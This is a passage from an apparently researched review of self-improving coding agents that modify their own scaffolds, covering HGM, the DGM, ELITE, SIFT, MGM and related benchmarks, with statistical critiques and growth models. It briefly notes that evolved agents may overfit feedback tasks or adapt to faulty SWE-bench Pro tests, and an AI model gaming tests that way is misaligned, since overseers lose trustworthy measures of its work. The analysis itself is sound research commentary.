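In the proof's setting, the Gödel Machine chooses whether a parent or its new child will make the next modification. It can never return to the agent it rejects, so every agent it can still reach belongs to the clade of the one it keeps. The expected final result of keeping an agent is therefore that agent's CMP, so the best decision is to keep the agent with the higher CMP.

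The theorem shows that anyone who knows where each choice will lead can choose well. It doesn't show whether HGM's estimate is close to the true CMP, or whether good coders are good modifiers. Wang and colleagues describe HGM as an approximation of the Gödel Machine, but how close it comes depends on how accurate the estimate is.

### The correlations

To check the estimate, Wang and colleagues found the best score among the descendants of each agent in a finished run, excluding the agent itself. They then measured how closely this score correlated with the number the system had used to choose parents. For SICA and the DGM, that number is based on the agent's own benchmark score. For HGM, it is the clade estimate. They removed the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant from the clade estimate, so that it would not include part of what it was meant to predict.

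| Guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA: own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| DGM: own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| HGM: clade estimate | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

In the weighted columns, estimates based on more tests count for more. These figures come from the October 2025 version of the paper. In the abstract published at the ICLR 2026 conference, Wang and colleagues still claim a mismatch between score and metaproductivity.

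HGM's estimate has the highest correlation in every column, but its lead on SWE-bench is much smaller without the weighting. Its correlation there falls from 0.778 to 0.512, which suggests that a few heavily tested agents strongly influence the weighted result.

The samples are small. SICA tested only six agents on SWE-bench before it broke down, so at most five had descendants. With five data points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.444 runs from about −0.72 to 0.95. The figures also appear to come from each system's own run. If so, the table compares three guides on three different sets of agents. A fairer comparison would calculate both the agent's own score and the clade estimate for the same agents.

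### What inheritance alone would predict

The correlations would be hard to interpret even if they were exact. If coding skill and self-modification skill were unrelated, and every agent's edits were equally good on average, high scorers would still tend to have high-scoring children, because a child starts with its parent's code.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Let the agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and let each edit change the child's true score by a random amount, also with a standard deviation of 4 points. Measurement adds noise. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, tested four agents three more times each on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks, using GPT-5-mini, which also solved the tasks in HGM's SWE-bench run. An agent's score typically varied by 3 to 4 points between tests. With 4 points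 of noise, the correlation between a parent's measured score and its child's is

$$r=\frac{4^2}{\sqrt{(4^2+4^2)(4^2+4^2+4^2)}}=\frac{16}{\sqrt{32\times 48}}\approx 0.41$$

The score-based guides had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44, so inheritance and noise could produce similar figures without any coupling.

If the skills are strongly coupled, so that each extra point of skill in the parent adds half a point to the average gain from its edits, the correlation rises only to 0.51. If each extra point instead subtracts half a point, the correlation falls to 0.24. A correlation based on a dozen agents has a standard error of about 0.25, so it couldn't reliably distinguish these cases. The model is a rough guide, since it considers a single child and the published figures use the best of all descendants.

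The higher correlations for HGM have a similar explanation. An agent's branches all inherit its code, so the scores in one branch help predict the best score in another. The clade estimate also combines tests from many agents, so it is less noisy than one agent's score. Wang and colleagues mention this as an advantage of their method. The lower noise would improve the correlation even if every agent were equally good at editing.

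An agent's age also affects how good its best descendant is. The first agent is the ancestor of every other agent, so its best descendant is the best agent created in the whole run, but its own score is usually among the lowest. In a single line of agents that score 40%, 45%, 50% and 55%, the first three have the same best descendant, so their own scores cannot predict any difference between them. Each of the three also produced a child that scored 5 points higher than it did. Late agents are at a disadvantage because they have had less time to produce descendants.

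Comparing agents by how much their descendants improved on them is biased against high scorers, because of regression to the mean. Suppose three agents can each solve 45% of the tasks but happen to score 40%, 45% and 50%. If their edits make no difference, their children will average 45%. The lowest scorer then seems to have improved its children by 5 points, and the highest scorer seems to have made its children worse by 5. The growth score that Zhang and colleagues used to pick hyperagents for transfer also subtracts the ancestor's score, so it somewhat favors agents that scored low by chance.

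A better analysis would retest parents and children and plot the children's scores against their parents'. If all agents edit equally well, a parent that scores 10 points higher should have children that score 10 points higher on average, a slope of 1. A steeper slope would be evidence of coupling between coding skill and self-modification skill. The analysis would have to correct for noise in the parents' scores, because noise flattens the slope and could hide the effect. A slope below 1 would still be ambiguous, since better agents may have less left to improve.

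The published correlations show that, in these runs, a single agent's score was a poor guide to which clade would produce the best agent. This is a narrower claim than the name "mismatch" suggests, because it could be true whether high scorers were better at self-modification, worse at it or no different.

### Does choosing by clade find better agents?

If the benchmark score were a seriously misleading guide, a search that relied on it less should find better agents. Wang and colleagues gave each system 800 task attempts. HGM's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot, HGM scored 30.5%, the DGM 27.1% and SICA 25.4%, which match 18, 16 and 15 tasks out of 59.

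Wang and colleagues report one result per system on each benchmark, and a difference of two tasks is within the variation that Fu and colleagues found when they retested a single agent. HGM and the DGM also differ in more than how they choose parents. HGM tests an agent on one task at a time and creates a new agent whenever the number of agents is at most $N^{0.6}$, where $N$ is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, it has about 55 agents. The DGM tests each promising child on 60 tasks, so 800 tests cover about 13 such children. HGM's small lead may therefore come from trying more edits.

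The saving in time is clearer. HGM used 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the DGM.

Fu and colleagues point out, however, that an agent tested on a few tasks at a time may score well just because it was given easy ones. Wang and colleagues noticed a related bias when HGM ran many tests in parallel. Easy tasks finished first, so many new agents looked excellent after ten results and much worse later. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests.

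A later paper, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, offers a better comparison of HGM and the DGM, with three runs of each on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. HGM's final agents averaged 88.3% and the DGM's averaged 86.7%, a difference of one task. The ranges overlapped (86.7–90.0% for HGM and 85.0–88.3% for the DGM). In single runs with Qwen-3.7-Plus, the DGM was ahead by one task. Replacing the agent's own score with the clade estimate has so far made little measurable difference to the final result.

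### Evolution without task scores

The same paper introduces ELITE (Explore-then-Integrate), which improves an agent without using benchmark scores. ELITE keeps one current agent instead of an archive and runs for ten generations.

In each generation, the language model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, and proposes seven improvements. The agent then makes each improvement in a separate copy of itself. A script rejects copies that do not compile, cannot load their tools or have changed files they were not allowed to change.

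Next, the agent reviews a summary of every copy, reads the full changes in the one to three most promising, and writes a new version of itself that combines the best ideas. A second script then tests whether the new version can call its tools and run its main program correctly. If it can, it replaces the current agent. Otherwise, the old version stays.

The model therefore relies on its own reading of the code instead of the benchmark score. It has to recognize which changes complement, duplicate or conflict with one another, and which are unfinished or needlessly complicated. In one generation, for example, one copy could report whether a command had failed, another could read very long output without timing out, and the combined version could do both.

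The table shows the average results of three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DGM and HGM used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks for feedback during the search, and none of the systems used the other two benchmarks.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

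ELITE came within three points of HGM on the tasks HGM had used for feedback, and did better on the other two benchmarks. The DGM and HGM agents gained more than 25 points on SWE-bench Pro but almost nothing elsewhere. Much of what they learned may have been specific to those 60 tasks, and SWE-bench Pro also has many faulty tests that an agent could adapt to.

The other two benchmarks had only 50 tasks each, so one task was worth two percentage points. Still, ELITE's lowest score on SWE-bench Verified was 72.0%, higher than the best DGM or HGM score of 68.0%. The lead was smaller on Polyglot, where ELITE's lowest score was 68.0% and the best DGM or HGM score was 66.0%.

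A variant of ELITE gives more direct evidence about selection by score. Like ELITE, it made seven copies in each generation. It then tested them on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the top scorer instead of combining changes. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, but 70.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot. In this single run, too, selecting by score helped only on the benchmark that supplied the scores.

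Such different methods ended so close together on SWE-bench Pro partly because the starting agent was easy to improve. In one ELITE run, six of the first seven copies scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the other scored 3.3%. Almost any of the proposed changes would have raised the score by about 20 points, so it hardly mattered which one the search selected, as long as it wasn't the broken copy. The first combined version scored 81.7%. Four more accepted versions brought the score to 86.7%, with two drops along the way.

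Avoiding broken copies was essential. Without the two scripts, ELITE's average on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4%, slightly below the starting agent's score.

ELITE also improved a less primitive starting scaffold, the established coding agent mini-swe-agent. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the model, the score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, from 70.0% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 72.0% to 78.0% on Polyglot.

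These results count against the idea that a search has to select good coders to make progress. They aren't evidence against coupling itself, because ELITE's agents also modify themselves, and a better editing tool would help them do so whether or not the search had measured their coding. A run in which the first ELITE agent made every edit would show whether the later agents had become better modifiers. ELITE also proposes and combines changes differently from the other systems, and it cost less, at about $8 per run compared with $30 for HGM and $45 for the DGM.

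### Judging agents by their code

Fu and colleagues' system, SIFT, supplements benchmark scores with comparisons by a language model judge. The judge reads the source files of two agents and decides which is more likely to perform well. It doesn't see the benchmark tasks or the agents' scores.

Each new agent is compared with up to ten strong agents from the archive. SIFT then uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into a ranking. The model gives every agent $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ such that

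$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}$$

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-(r_b+r_a)}}{1+v_i}$$

where $r_b$ is its rank according to the judge, $r_a$ is its rank by benchmark score, and $v_i$ is the number of times it has already been a parent. The best rank is 0. Dropping one place in either ranking divides the weight by about 2.7, so the judge's opinion and the score count equally. An agent that is still waiting for its tests temporarily takes its parent's score.

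One comparison by the judge costs about 4 cents, while testing an agent on 50 tasks from the Polyglot benchmark with o3-mini costs about $6.

Fu and colleagues found the clearest benefit on Terminal-Bench. During the search, the top scorer solved 19 of 50 tasks and the judge's pick solved 18. They then tested both agents three times on all 89 tasks. The judge's pick averaged 36.7%, while the top scorer averaged 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%.

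The top scorer's code had two problems. Its main new feature, a step for checking its own work, was switched off by default. It also started a new shell for every command while telling the model that the shell kept its state. The judge spotted both problems, which the results of 50 tasks had not revealed.

On the full Polyglot benchmark with o3-mini, SIFT scored 35.1% with a GPT-5.4 judge and 29.8% without a judge. Three more o3-mini runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The judge was a stronger model than the one solving the tasks, so part of the gain may come from its greater skill in agent design. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement isn't purely self-judged.

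An example from a SIFT run resembles the mismatch that Wang and colleagues describe. The judge gave its highest rating to an agent that several others had outscored, and that agent's child got the best score in the run, 42%. But this is one example that Fu and colleagues selected for illustration. They also ask the judge only which agent is likely to perform better, so most of the SIFT results are about measuring coding skill more accurately. Researchers could instead ask a judge which agent would be better at editing other agents, then check its answers against the scores of the compared agents' children.

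### Giving the modifier better evidence

HGM and SIFT change which agent makes the next edit. The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, or MGM, chooses parents in the same way as HGM but gives them more information. An HGM agent modifies itself after looking at the log of one failed task. MGM can use three kinds of evidence:

- the log of one failed task, as in HGM
- two logs from the same agent on different tasks, which may reveal a recurring weakness
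- two logs of the same task, one of them from an agent in another lineage, which may have solved it

The third kind lets an agent learn from an agent in another branch of the archive. It has to work out what the other agent did differently and adapt the idea to its own scaffold, rather than copy the code. The comparison uses logs from tests the search has already run, so it needs no extra tests. MGM also gives agents tasks that others have failed, so that there are more logs to compare.

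The paper's explanation is that comparing failed tasks narrows down the possible causes. Suppose a failed task depends on five parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. An agent that picks a part at random has a one-in-five chance of finding the fault. If a second task failed for the same reason and depends on only two of those parts, an agent that compares the tasks can raise its chance to one in two. The comparison makes the agent more likely to edit the right part, even though it is no better at editing code.

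MGM and HGM each used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the model and had a budget of 200 task attempts and 24 modifications. On SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent solved 68.3% of 60 tasks, HGM's best agent solved 73.3% and MGM's solved 78.3%. The difference was much larger on Polyglot, where the starting score was 50.8%, HGM reached 77.9% and MGM reached 93.2%.

The agents evolved on Polyglot were also tested on two other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, MGM's agent scored 26.7% and HGM's scored 13.3%, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent. On SWE-bench Multilingual, MGM's agent scored 55.0%, HGM's scored 43.3%, and the starting agent scored 41.7%.

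These results also come from single runs. Without the comparison between lineages, MGM scored 74.6% on Polyglot, slightly less than HGM, even though it still had one more kind of evidence than HGM. A difference of a few points is therefore weak evidence, but the 15-point gap between the full MGM and HGM is stronger evidence.

Giving the modifier better evidence thus made a larger difference than switching from the DGM's way of choosing parents to HGM's, although the two comparisons used different models and budgets. This fits the view that diagnosing an agent's failures was a bottleneck, and coding benchmarks test that skill only indirectly. The MGM paper suggests that a model specialized in coding could be worse at self-improvement than a weaker coder with better general reasoning, because self-improvement requires working out from the logs why an agent failed.

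## Are the best problem-solving models also the best improvers?

The *Mendel Gödel Machine* paper suggests that a language model that is a strong coder may be a weak improver, and several studies have compared models on how well they improve an agent. These comparisons are only indirect evidence about agents that share a frozen model. But if large differences in problem-solving skill between models do not predict which one improves agents best, the much smaller differences between scaffolds in an archive are less likely to predict which scaffold does.

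### Coding scores beside scaffold edits

Lin and colleagues compared seven models as modifiers and also report how well six of them solve coding tasks themselves. Each modifier updated the scaffold of each of three solvers (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B), and its gain is the solvers' average improvement in percentage points. MCP-Atlas tests the use of online tools, and SkillsBench has 86 tasks from 11 fields.

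| Modifier | Its own SWE-bench Verified score | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Gain on MCP-Atlas | Gain on SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
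| Qwen3.5-9B | Not reported | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

Opus 4.6 solves about 20 times as many SWE-bench tasks as Qwen3-32B, but the two models' edits to other agents' scaffolds produced almost the same gains on that benchmark. Lin and colleagues conclude that skill at updating a scaffold is "flat", meaning that it barely changes with a model's problem-solving ability.

For the six models with a known coding score, the rank correlation between that score and the gain is about −0.4 on SWE-bench, 0.7 on MCP-Atlas and 0.5 on SkillsBench. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so these results are compatible with no relationship or a moderate one. The gains are also noisy. On SWE-bench, sampling error alone could move a modifier's average by about a point, and the best and worst modifiers differ by only 2.3 points.

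The job was also easier than rewriting an agent. On SWE-bench, the modifiers could write only "skills", files of guidance that the solver can load, and could not change its tools. In one SkillsBench example, Opus 4.6 kept failing a data-processing task because it left out a filtering step. A model can notice a missing step like this and write it down without much programming skill. The small Qwen3.5-9B and Opus itself each wrote a skill with the same five steps, and Opus solved the task with either one.

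The size of the improvement depended far more on which model solved the tasks than on which model wrote the edits. The best available edits raised Qwen3-235B's SWE-bench score by 19.3 points and Opus 4.6's by 2.6, probably because Opus already solved most of the tasks it could. Qwen3-32B had the most room to improve but gained only 4.4 points. On SkillsBench, it loaded a skill in 25% of its attempts and followed the guidance in 14% of those, according to a model judge.

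### Rewriting another agent's code

Models differ much more when they have to rework a whole program. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a small, deliberately plain agent to improve. For one of the four tasks, the agent had about 130 lines of Python and three tools. The five models could change almost any file, but not the model inside the agent.

It could test its versions on development tasks, where it saw full logs, and on validation tasks, where it saw only the average score. The budget allowed four complete passes through each set. The modifier then had to choose one version, and a separate server scored that version on held-out tasks. The result is a normalized gain,

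$$g=\frac{\text{final score}-\text{starting score}}{1-\text{starting score}}$$

so an improvement from 40% to 70% counts as 0.5, half of what was possible. This makes some allowance for agents that start well, though the last tasks an agent fails are usually the hardest ones to fix.

The table shows the results when all modifiers worked in the same scaffold, OpenCode. Ursekar and colleagues treat differences smaller than the value in the last row as noise.

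| Modifier | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Noise threshold | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.054 | 0.035 |

In Ursekar and colleagues' benchmark, Opus 5 is clearly the best improver and Terra is last everywhere. This is hard to reconcile with improvement skill being similar across models, and the most likely reason for the disagreement is what the job requires. They argue that a modifier in their benchmark has to diagnose failures from incomplete evidence, ration its tests, tell real improvements from noise and decide what to deploy. They do not compare the results with the models' coding scores, so the benchmark does not show whether better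 coders are better improvers. It also limits how often a model can test its agent but not how long it can think, which may favour models that think longer about each edit.

In the search logs, broader changes went with larger gains. The models rarely studied failure logs in detail, and those that did gained no more than the others, which is surprising if diagnosis is the bottleneck. This seems to conflict with the Mendel Gödel Machine's results, where extra logs helped a lot. Both findings could be true if models read logs closely mainly when they are stuck, or if comparing several logs is more useful than reading one at a time.

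Ursekar and colleagues also ran each model in its developer's own scaffold. On OfficeQA, Sol's gain was 0.49 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 0.29 in OpenCode. Kimi K3's was 0.59 in its developer's scaffold and 0.41 in OpenCode. So changing the scaffold while keeping the same model can produce a much better modifier, and a search over scaffolds depends on this. But no scaffold was better for every model, and they ran each pairing only twice.

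GAIA's starting agent was a stub that did not work, so this task measures something slightly different. Sol in Codex reached 0.49 on it, level with Opus 5's best result. On each of the three tasks that began with a working agent, Opus 5's best result was well ahead of Sol's. Building an agent and improving one may therefore require different skills.

### Building a scaffold, then revising it

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) measured problem-solving and self-improvement separately in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* Each model started from an almost empty repository and built a scaffold for playing the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. It then played five development games, read the logs, scores and costs, and revised the scaffold. It repeated this cycle once. The model also played 20 held-out games with each version of the scaffold, but received no feedback from them.

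The study tested seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Each of these nine conditions had three independent runs, for a total of 27 lineages. Each game is scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores for efficiency. An agent gets full marks for a level if it finishes in as few moves as a human baseline, and a quarter of the marks if it needs twice as many.

Lehmann and Vahdati distinguish four capabilities:

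- building a scaffold that runs
- repairing it when it crashes or cannot interact with a game
- turning the evidence in the logs into a specific change
- choosing changes that help on held-out tasks

The models had little trouble with most of the building and revising. All 27 runs produced a working scaffold. In 35 of the 81 stages, the new version failed a basic check and the model repaired it. All 54 revisions addressed at least one problem backed by evidence in the logs.

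Choosing helpful changes was much harder. Over two revisions, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the development games but by only 2.80 on the held-out games, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35. Lehmann and Vahdati call the difference the harness adaptation gap. For version $t$, with $J$ for the average score, it is

$$G_t=\big[J_{\text{dev}}(H_t)-J_{\text{dev}}(H_0)\big]-\big[J_{\text{test}}(H_t)-J_{\text{test}}(H_0)\big]$$

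$H_0$ is the first version and $H_t$ is the revised one. After two revisions, the gap was 5.62 points (1.78 to 9.77). The first versions scored about the same on both sets of games, 26.1 and 24.5, so the gap opened during revision. Its size is uncertain, since leaving out one particular development game reduces it to 3.02 points.

The models could keep the old version if they saw no good reason to change it, but none ever did. Even the smallest revision added or removed 84 lines, and the median was 449. Deploying whichever of the three versions scored highest on the development games would have done better, with a held-out gain of 4.53 points (0.81 to 8.68). This rule keeps the first version in nine lineages and cuts the number that end up worse from 12 to 5. It serves much the same purpose as the DGM's archive, but Lehmann and Vahdati devised it after seeing the held-out results, so it still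 needs a fresh test.

Revisions that looked sensible had opposite results in two of GPT-5.6 Sol's lineages. In one, the logs showed that three games had hit the scaffold's own limit of 100 decisions. Sol raised the limit, improved how the scaffold tracked objects and animations, and had it remember completed levels. The held-out score rose from 29 to 54. In the other, Sol replaced a long running conversation with separate calls and a short notebook. Over the two revisions, the cost per game fell from $31 to $7, and the score fell from 44 to 22.

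The averages for each condition give a first answer on whether the best players were also the best improvers. (GPT-6 Astra's averages follow from the overall means and the other models' scores. The changes come from unrounded figures.)

| Model and reasoning effort | First version | After two revisions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 82.9 | 94.4 | +11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 42.0 | 41.9 | 0.0 |
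| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 31.3 | 40.0 | +8.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 26.2 | 28.6 | +2.4 |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 21.1 | 23.8 | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 11.7 | 15.4 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 4.2 | 0.7 | −3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |

The model with the highest starting score gained the most, even though it had the least room to gain. The rank correlation between starting score and change is about 0.6. These results seem to support the idea that good problem solvers are good improvers.

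The support is weak because the changes vary so much within a condition. The scores of Sol's three lineages at high effort changed by +33, −15 and −11 points. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged scaffold ten times, its score had a standard deviation of 4 points, so a change averaged over three lineages could easily be off by 3 points from measurement noise alone. Only the gains for Astra and for Opus 5 at extra high effort stand out from this variation.

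The same model built the scaffold and played through it, so a low score could come from poor building or poor playing. Lehmann and Vahdati separated the two by having some models play through scaffolds that others had built. Sonnet 5's scaffolds still scored close to zero when Sol used them, which means the scaffolds were poor. Terra and Luna did no better with Sol's scaffolds than with their own, so their weakness was in playing.

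Sonnet 5 built much worse puzzle-playing scaffolds than Sol, but in HarnessOpt-Bench, working in the same OpenCode scaffold, it improved the OfficeQA agent much more than Sol did. Different settings might explain part of the reversal, but the models' ranking seems to depend heavily on what they have to improve.

The gains were small even though scores had room to rise, except perhaps Astra's. Tycho, a scaffold that Lehmann and Vahdati had earlier helped develop under human direction, scores 100 on every game with Opus 5 at extra high effort, while the model's own scaffolds averaged 40 at that setting. But Tycho's developers could use all 25 games when choosing its final design, and Tycho calls the model hundreds of times per game, compared with about 18 for the model's own scaffolds.

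OpenCode made every edit in the experiment and was never itself modified. The revised scaffolds only played games, so the study measures how well a model improves a scaffold, not whether an improved scaffold makes the next improvement easier.

### Gains per dollar

A model that improves an agent by 30 points for $100 might be a better improver than one that achieves 40 points for $1,000. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, take this into account by dividing the gain by its cost. For a run that ends at checkpoint $T$, an agent's plasticity is

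$$P_T=\frac{S_T-S_0}{C_T}$$

where $S_0$ and $S_T$ are its held-out scores at the start and the end, and $C_T$ is what it has spent on practice and on revising its tools and notes. The researchers report it in points per $1,000.

This ratio falls if an agent keeps spending after it has stopped improving. For their main comparison, they therefore fit a smooth rising curve to the scores and measure plasticity at the point where the curve has completed 90% of its rise. If the curve has risen less than 10 points by then, they set plasticity to zero.

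The agents played chess, Go on a small board, and Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. Each game began with an empty conversation. Between rounds, the model studied its practice games and revised a store of Python tools, strategy notes and other records that all later games could use. After 20 rounds of revision, the models could be ranked in three ways.

Claude Fable 5 finished highest on the harder of two chess settings, where its held-out score rose from 37.5% to 73.3% (averaged over the last five checkpoints). Claude Opus 5 gained more, going from 25.0% to 66.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol started near zero and reached 36.9%, a gain about as large as Fable 5's. Across the board games, Sol gained the most per dollar, with a plasticity of 298 points per $1,000, compared with 233 for Opus 5, 57 for Fable 5 and 14 for the older Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Luna made no reliable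 gain and scored zero.

The dollar ranking depends partly on what companies charge. If Anthropic halved the price of Fable 5, the model's plasticity would double without any change in how it learns.

The order also changes from game to game. In NetHack, a long dungeon-exploration game, Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420 over 40 rounds of revision. Claude Opus 5.5, which wasn't in the board-game comparison, rose from about 2,000 to 6,000. None of the other five models showed a reliable rise. With only ten games per checkpoint, Sol's decline may be chance, but its large board-game gains clearly did not carry over to NetHack. The scaffold changed along with the game, because the NetHack agents started from Codex or Claude Code instead of the bare scaffold used for board games.

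Opus 4.8 is a clearer case because it played Go and Hex under the same setup. It improved substantially at Hex, but its Go score dropped from 40% to between 10% and 25%. Unless noise explains the difference, its skill as an improver depends on the game. Singh and colleagues therefore treat plasticity as a property of an agent in a particular setting and warn against a universal ranking.

Improvement can break down when an agent doesn't use the work it has saved. In chess, Luna did not use its saved tools and notes at about 98% of the moves where one was relevant, much as Qwen3-32B often failed to load its skills. Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sol failed to use theirs at only 2–6% of such moves. But Opus 4.8 improved far less than the other three, so using saved work is not enough if the work is poor or the agent applies it badly.

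Some of that saved work required programming. In one run, Fable 5 wrote a chess engine, a program that looks ahead to choose moves, and fixed it after specific losses. For example, after failing to win from winning positions, it changed how the engine handled repeated positions, which can lead to a draw. Coding skill probably helps with writing and fixing such programs.

Unlike a better editing tool in the DGM, however, a chess engine does not help an agent make its next edit. The tools and notes improve play, but the code that runs the agent and the procedure for revising its store stay the same. High plasticity therefore shows that an agent learns a game efficiently, but it may not make the agent better at modifying itself. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Lehmann and Vahdati tested the models on repairing software, so their studies cannot show how a coding score relates to improvement.

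### When a program decides which edits to keep

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is partly about coding, reports the most uniform success. Three models revised their own scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks across several apps. Performance improved for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, both on the tasks whose logs the model could read and on a second set whose logs it never saw.

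Self-Harness groups the failures in the logs by cause, and the model proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. A separate program tests every edit on both sets of tasks. It accepts an edit only if performance improves on at least one set and drops on neither, and it merges the accepted edits into the scaffold.

The program thus supplies the ability that Lehmann and Vahdati found lacking. A model in Self-Harness does not have to recognize when an edit it proposes is bad, and the option of changing nothing is built in.

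The same rule weakens the evidence, though. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call the second set "held-out", but its results decide which edits survive, so it is not held out in the usual sense. An edit that has no real effect can also pass by chance on both sets. Because the rule rejects any edit that appears to lower either score, an improvement in all nine cases is less remarkable than it sounds. The smallest gain on the second set, for the model GLM-5 on SWE-bench, was from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one more success in 66 attempts (two at each of 33 tasks).

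Other gains are far too large for luck. GLM-5's score on the second set of AppWorld tasks rose from 41.1% to 77.8%.

The order of the models is again different. These are the overall scores on the two coding and command-line benchmarks.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, before | After | Terminal-Bench 2.0, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 52.0% | 55.5% | 46.1% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 46.0% | 52.5% | 42.2% | 53.9% |
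| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.5% | 41.5% | 18.0% | 36.7% |

On both benchmarks, the worst solver gained the most and the best solver gained the least, the reverse of the pattern in the ARC-AGI-3 study. Differences in room to improve don't fully explain this, since Qwen3.5 closed 27% of the distance to a perfect score on SWE-bench and GLM-5 closed only 7%. This doesn't show that Qwen3.5 is better at modifying scaffolds, because each model edited only its own. Qwen3.5 may have made more mistakes that a short instruction could prevent. One of its retained edits was an instruction not to repeat a failed command with exactly the same settings.

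Even a strong solver can make its own scaffold worse if it has no reliable check on its edits. In the Terminal-Bench experiments by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was the best of three models at the tasks. When the models had to revise their scaffolds without test results, GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini each gained about 2 points. With test results, no model's score fell, so the tests seem to have prevented GPT-5.4's loss.

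An agent can keep completing edits to itself without getting better. In *SEAGym*, much worse versions sometimes replaced useful ones from the middle of a run. Lehmann and Vahdati cite one of its runs, in which the system completed 39 of 40 planned updates while its success rate on test tasks fell by 14.5 percentage points.

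## What follows for compounding growth if the skills come apart

Premise 3 of the argument for self-improving agents is that gains compound from one generation to the next. A small growth model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how much this depends on the link between coding skill and self-modification skill.

### How coupling affects growth

Let $x_t$ be the coding skill that a line of agents has gained after $t$ generations, in percentage points. The first agent's edit adds $m$ points. After that, every point of skill gained so far changes the size of the next gain by $c$ points:

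$$x_{t+1}=x_t+m+c\,x_t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x_t=m\,\frac{(1+c)^t-1}{c}$$

The coupling strength $c$ is positive if better coders are better modifiers, and negative if the edits that improve an agent's coding make it a worse modifier. If $c$ is 0, the total gain is $mt$. The table gives the total gain when $m$ is 1 point.

| Generation | $c$ = 0.1 | $c$ = 0 | $c$ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
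| 10 | 15.9 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 57.3 | 20.0 | 8.8 |

The twentieth edit adds about 6 points if $c$ is 0.1 and about a tenth of a point if $c$ is −0.1. With the negative value, the total can never exceed 10 points.

These runs are hard to tell apart early on. At generation 10, the compounding run is 5.9 points ahead of the steady one, which is less than the standard error of a single 60-task score. Fitting a curve to all ten scores hardly helps, because the forecaster doesn't know $m$ either. A run that gains 1.5 points every generation stays within 1.4 points of the compounding run for the first ten generations. By generation 20, it has gained 30 points, while the compounding run has gained 57.

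### A ceiling hides the coupling

A benchmark score can't grow exponentially for long, and a frozen language model probably stops it well short of 100%. Let $K$ be the largest gain that any scaffold could achieve with that model, and suppose that edits achieve less as the remaining room shrinks:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+(m+c\,x_t)\left(1-\frac{x_t}{K}\right)$$

The first bracket is the modifier's skill, and the second is the share of the room that is left. A score curve shows only their product. Very different combinations can therefore produce nearly the same curve, as in these three runs:

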